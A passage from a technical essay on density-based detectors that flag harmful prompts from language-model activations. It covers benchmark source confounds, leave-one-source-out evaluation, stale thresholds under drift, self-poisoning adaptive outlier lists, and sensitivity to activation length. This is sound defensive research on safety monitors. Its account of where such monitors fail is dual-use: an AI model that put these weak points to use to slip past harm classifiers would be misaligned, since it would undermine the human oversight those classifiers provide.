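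A density fitted only to safe examples cannot learn incidental differences between safe and harmful datasets, because its fitting data include no harmful examples. We think this is an advantage over a probe. But the density still describes the particular datasets it was fitted to, and it responds to changes along every direction, not only those that separate two training classes. It may therefore generalise better than a probe to a new kind of harm and worse to a new kind of harmless text. The video results are consistent with the second prediction, though they come from images.

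### What this implies for benchmarks

A benchmark that takes safe text from one source and harmful text from another can greatly overstate how well a density model detects harm. Return to the example with 4,096 entries, where text from source B differs from text from source A by 0.2 standard deviations in every entry. Suppose that harm adds a separate shift of 4 standard deviations along one direction, and that the developer fits a Gaussian to harmless text from source A. The approximate AUROCs are:

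| Harmful test examples | Harmless test examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Source B | Source A | 0.92 |
| Source A | Source A | 0.55 |
| Source B | Source B | 0.55 |
| Source A | Source B | 0.13 |

The detector is equally bad at recognising harm in all four cases. Benchmarks are usually designed like the first row, where nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the difference in source. Even harmless text from source B would score above harmless text from source A, with an AUROC of 0.90.

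Most comparisons in *Trust The Typical* are more exposed to this problem than those of Chen and colleagues, who included the safe parts of their harmful benchmarks in their safe data.

A developer can use Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, which needs no harmful examples, to check for this problem. If the detector separates two harmless collections nearly as well as it separates safe from harmful text, the benchmark is mostly measuring which collection the text came from. A stricter test of whether the detector responds to harm pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same subject and format.

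Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation needs a small change for a safe-only density. Leaving out a harmful dataset makes no difference to the fit, because the fit never included it. What the developer has to leave out is each source of harmless text:

1. Fit the density to all the harmless sources except one, and set the threshold on held-out examples from those sources.
2. Measure the false-positive rate on the source left out.
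3. Compare harmful examples with the harmless examples from that same source, as well as with the familiar ones.
4. Repeat for every source and report each result separately.

If the developer uses harmful examples to choose the layer or the number of components, those examples must also come from datasets not used in the final test. David and Fomin partly follow this design by comparing every harmful dataset with the same pool of harmless prompts. This makes the results comparable between harmful datasets, but each one can still differ from the pool in format.

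An average can hide much larger drops on individual datasets. Fomin notes that the overall drop on Llama was only 8.4 points partly because some harmless collections were easy under either method. On individual datasets with official test sets, accuracy dropped by between 1.2 and 25.4 points. The number of sources also limits what the evaluation can establish. If a developer has five harmless sources and a sixth comes from the same population, the sixth still has a one-in-six chance of having a higher false-positive rate than any of the five.

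### Thresholds that go stale

A small shift in the data can make a detector's threshold wrong even when the detector still ranks inputs well. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied 96 combinations of data and features from vision, text and document encoders. Detectors calibrated on training data for a 10% false-positive rate flagged 19.4% of ordinary test inputs, compared with 10.0% for detectors calibrated on held-out examples from the test data.

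Both the variance and the mean of the features changed between the training and test data, but correcting the mean alone closed none of the gap. Correcting both closed about 75% of the gap when the detector used the true test values, but only about 38% when it had to estimate them from incoming data.

In high dimensions, even a small change in the data can substantially raise the false-positive rate. For a correctly fitted Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, a 0.9% increase in the variance of every direction raises it from 10% to 19.4%. Some of the drift that Balachandran measured may come from comparing fitting data with new data, rather than from a change in the distribution. As the section on few examples explained, distances are smaller on the fitting data than on new data from the same distribution. Networks also tend to produce more tightly clustered features on their own training examples.

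The error can be much larger when the new data come from a different source. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle-layer probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. The same threshold blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark and 15% of a set designed to test for unnecessary refusals. Both sets touch on sensitive subjects more often than general instructions do, so the increase reflects their content as well as their source.

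The simplest remedy is to collect recent traffic, have people remove the harmful examples, and set a new threshold on the rest. This restores the intended false-alarm rate for that traffic, but it has to be repeated when the traffic changes again, and it doesn't help if the scores no longer rank harmful examples above harmless ones. On new datasets, at a threshold that caught 90% of unusual frames, Rashidi's detectors raised a median of 32,456 false alarms an hour, about the same as the 32,400 expected from random scores at ten frames a second.

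Balachandran also proposes a way to recalibrate without labels. Suppose the target false-positive rate is 10% and outliers make up at most 20% of the traffic. The method flags only the top 8% of all inputs. Even if every flagged input were ordinary, the false-positive rate would be at most 10%, because at least 80% of the traffic is ordinary. The method estimates an upper limit on the share of outliers from the data and adds a margin for sampling error. It kept the false-positive rate within the target in all 1,695 affected test conditions, with an average of 4.2%, and typically caught about two-thirds of the outliers that a perfectly calibrated threshold would catch.

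Some of this loss is unavoidable. If outliers make up 5% of the traffic and look exactly like the most unusual 10% of ordinary inputs, the unusual region contains 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 14.5%, of the traffic. Without labels, this traffic looks the same as traffic from a harmless change that made unusual inputs more common. To keep the false-positive rate at 10% in that harmless case, the detector can flag at most 10% of the traffic, which is 69% of the traffic in the unusual region. Because the outliers there look the same as the ordinary inputs, the detector catches at most 69% of them.

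### Detectors that update on their own decisions

A developer might instead let the detector adapt continuously. One type of adaptive detector keeps a list of inputs it has flagged as outliers and gives a higher score to anything that resembles them. If ordinary inputs get onto the list, similar ordinary inputs receive higher scores, so more of them are added.

Detectors that update a list of supposed outliers can add ordinary inputs to it by mistake. Balachandran found that this happened most when outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, and that more than 90% of the inputs on the list were then ordinary. Updating the list lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. When outliers made up 1% of the data and arrived in bursts, updating made detection worse in all 96 settings. For detectors that updated a list of ordinary inputs instead,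 AUROC fell by only about 0.03.

A simple model explains why the list becomes so impure. Let ρ be the share of wrong entries already on the list, and suppose that a share *a* + *b*ρ of new entries is wrong. If *b* is below 1, the list settles at

ρ = *a* / (1 − *b*)

The measured value of *b* was about 0.95. At that value, if a detector starts with a clean list and 4.5% of its first additions are wrong, the list eventually becomes 90% wrong.

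A Gaussian has a similar problem if the developer keeps refitting it to the inputs it accepts. For example, if the data come from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution and the detector flags anything more than 1.96 fitted standard deviations from the mean, the first round flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Leaving those inputs out of the next fit reduces the fitted standard deviation to 0.87. The false-positive rate then rises to 8.8% in the second round and 11.3% in the third, and eventually settles at about 18%. If the developer also resets the threshold each time to the 95th percentile of the accepted scores, the rate keeps rising and reaches 43% after ten resets.

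Balachandran's remedy is to compare inputs with a fixed set of trusted examples to decide which ones to add to the list. With this check, the share of wrong entries stayed below about 11% in the standard tests. But by design, this detector ranked inputs no better than one that never updated. Adding thousands of correct examples to a list of ordinary inputs also changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. These results give a developer little reason to update the detector automatically. They are also relevant to AdaptiveGuard, whose published update tests used only correct flags.

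### Changes in activation length

The length (norm) of an activation can change even when its direction does not. If the fitted mean is zero, multiplying an activation by *c* multiplies its *D*² by *c*². In 4,096 dimensions, making every activation 1% longer raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 23%. Making every activation 1% shorter lowers it to about 0.5%, but the detector also misses more anomalies.

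Müller and Hein studied this effect in image classifiers. If the features were Gaussian, their squared lengths would stay close to tr Σ + |μ|², the total variance plus the squared length of the mean, as those of simulated features did. In classifiers where the Mahalanobis distance worked badly, the lengths of real features varied far more, both between and within classes. Lengthening the features of unfamiliar images made the detector catch more of them, and shortening the features made it catch fewer.

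Their remedy of scaling every vector to length 1 also makes the classes more alike in spread. One score measures how far the variances of individual classes differ from the shared covariance. Scaling reduced this score from 0.26 to 0.12 in one classifier and from 0.24 to 0.15 in another. It stayed at 0.05 in a third, where the distance already worked well. Müller and Hein add that mixtures, which could in principle model the differences between classes, have not yet worked as detectors on large image classifiers without changes to the network's training.

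Standardising each entry, as Chen and colleagues did before fitting their mixture, does not correct an activation's length. It uses fixed averages and standard deviations from the fitting set, so a new activation that is 1% too long stays 1% too long relative to the data.

Scaling also cannot correct a change in direction. Rashidi had already scaled every frame's vector to length 1, and the Gaussian detector still did no better than chance on new cameras. A language model developer can check whether scaling is worth trying by comparing activation lengths across prompt formats, sources and model versions. If the lengths hardly differ, any false alarms on new text must have another cause.
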